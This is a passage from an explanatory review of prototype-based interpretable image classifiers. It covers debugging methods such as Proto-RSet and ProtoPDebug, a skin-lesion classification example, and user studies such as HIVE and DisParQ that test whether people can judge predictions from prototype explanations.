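Proto-RSet guarantees that a rejected prototype has no weight, but the model may still use the pattern the user objected to. When Gautam and colleagues did almost the same thing, removing two stop-sign prototypes and refitting the last layer, the remaining prototypes brought the square's influence back. ProtoPDebug changes the backbone and the prototypes, so it can in principle remove the pattern itself if the marked patch contains it.

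A skin-cancer example in the same study shows how hard it can be to interpret a rejected region. The original model used 21 prototypes to sort photographs of skin lesions into seven types. The researchers identified ten that duplicated others or did not focus on the lesion. Removing nine of them raised accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. According to Proto-RSet, no model without the tenth could be equally good. When the researchers removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

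The model may have needed something outside the lesion, which would be worrying in a cancer classifier. Or the prototype may have used the lesion while its heat map highlighted another area. Proto-RSet can't distinguish these cases, because it measures how much the model needs a prototype, not which pixels the prototype uses. Covering the lesion and measuring the prototype's score would help distinguish them.

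### What users conclude from the pictures

All these methods rely on people to notice when something is wrong. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people do this in 19 studies with 950 participants recruited online. Most participants knew little about machine learning. The bird photographs came without species names, so participants had to judge the predictions from the explanations.

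In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. For ProtoPNet, they accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions but also 53.6% of the wrong ones. For ProtoTree, the figures were 66.0% and 62.8%. A convincing explanation is therefore only weak evidence that a prediction is correct. If a ProtoPNet is right 80% of the time, the predictions participants accept would be right about 85% of the time.

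In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and tried to pick the correct one. They were right 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, where guessing would give 25%. With Grad-CAM, an ordinary saliency map without prototypes, they were right 71.2% of the time. These figures cover only photographs that the models classified correctly.

People and models also judged similarity differently. For ProtoTree, the correlation between participants' similarity ratings and the model's scores was 0.06, and for ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues found no significant relationship. Participants still valued explanations. On average, they would choose a model without them only if it was 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate.

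Davoodi and colleagues object that HIVE doesn't present prototype models as they work, since it hides the similarity scores, and that it relies on fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, on which people often disagree. Kim and colleagues also simplified the explanations heavily and did not test bird experts. Users who saw the scores might do better, although the scores would not show whether a box was in the right place.

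Baniecki and Biecek (2025) found in *Birds look like cars* that prototype explanations can also be made misleading on purpose.

Newer studies report somewhat better results, mostly on easier or narrower questions. In *EPIC* (2025), which adds prototype explanations to already trained networks, people did better than chance at telling from the explanations which of two classes a model had chosen. In *ProDG* (2026), people chose which of two sets of generated prototypes better matched an image. They clearly beat chance on everyday photographs from ImageNet but found birds harder.

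*DisParQ* (2026) tested whether 120 people could predict where a model would find a prototype in a new image. They chose among four marked regions or "none of the above", and were right 69% of the time with DisParQ's prototypes, 60% with PIP-Net's and 52% with those of a third method, CFM. The correct answer was the region the model highlighted. A high score therefore means people understood the display, and they could score just as well even if the match did not come from the highlighted region.

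A more practical test is whether explanations help people foresee a model's mistakes. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran this test on a program that drives a car in a video game. The prototypes showed whole scenes instead of parts. Twenty-five people saw them, and another 25 got no explanation. The prototypes helped people anticipate failures without making them more confident overall, which is better than the general trust Kim and colleagues observed.

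Letting people correct a model can also change how much they trust it. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) studied models that base their predictions on named concepts instead of prototypes. Experts who could only read the explanations agreed with the model 81% of the time, 11 points above its accuracy. Experts who could also correct the concepts initially agreed 66% of the time, 4 points below the model's accuracy, and made more accurate decisions. For laypeople, making corrections increased agreement with the model but improved their accuracy only when the model was inaccurate.
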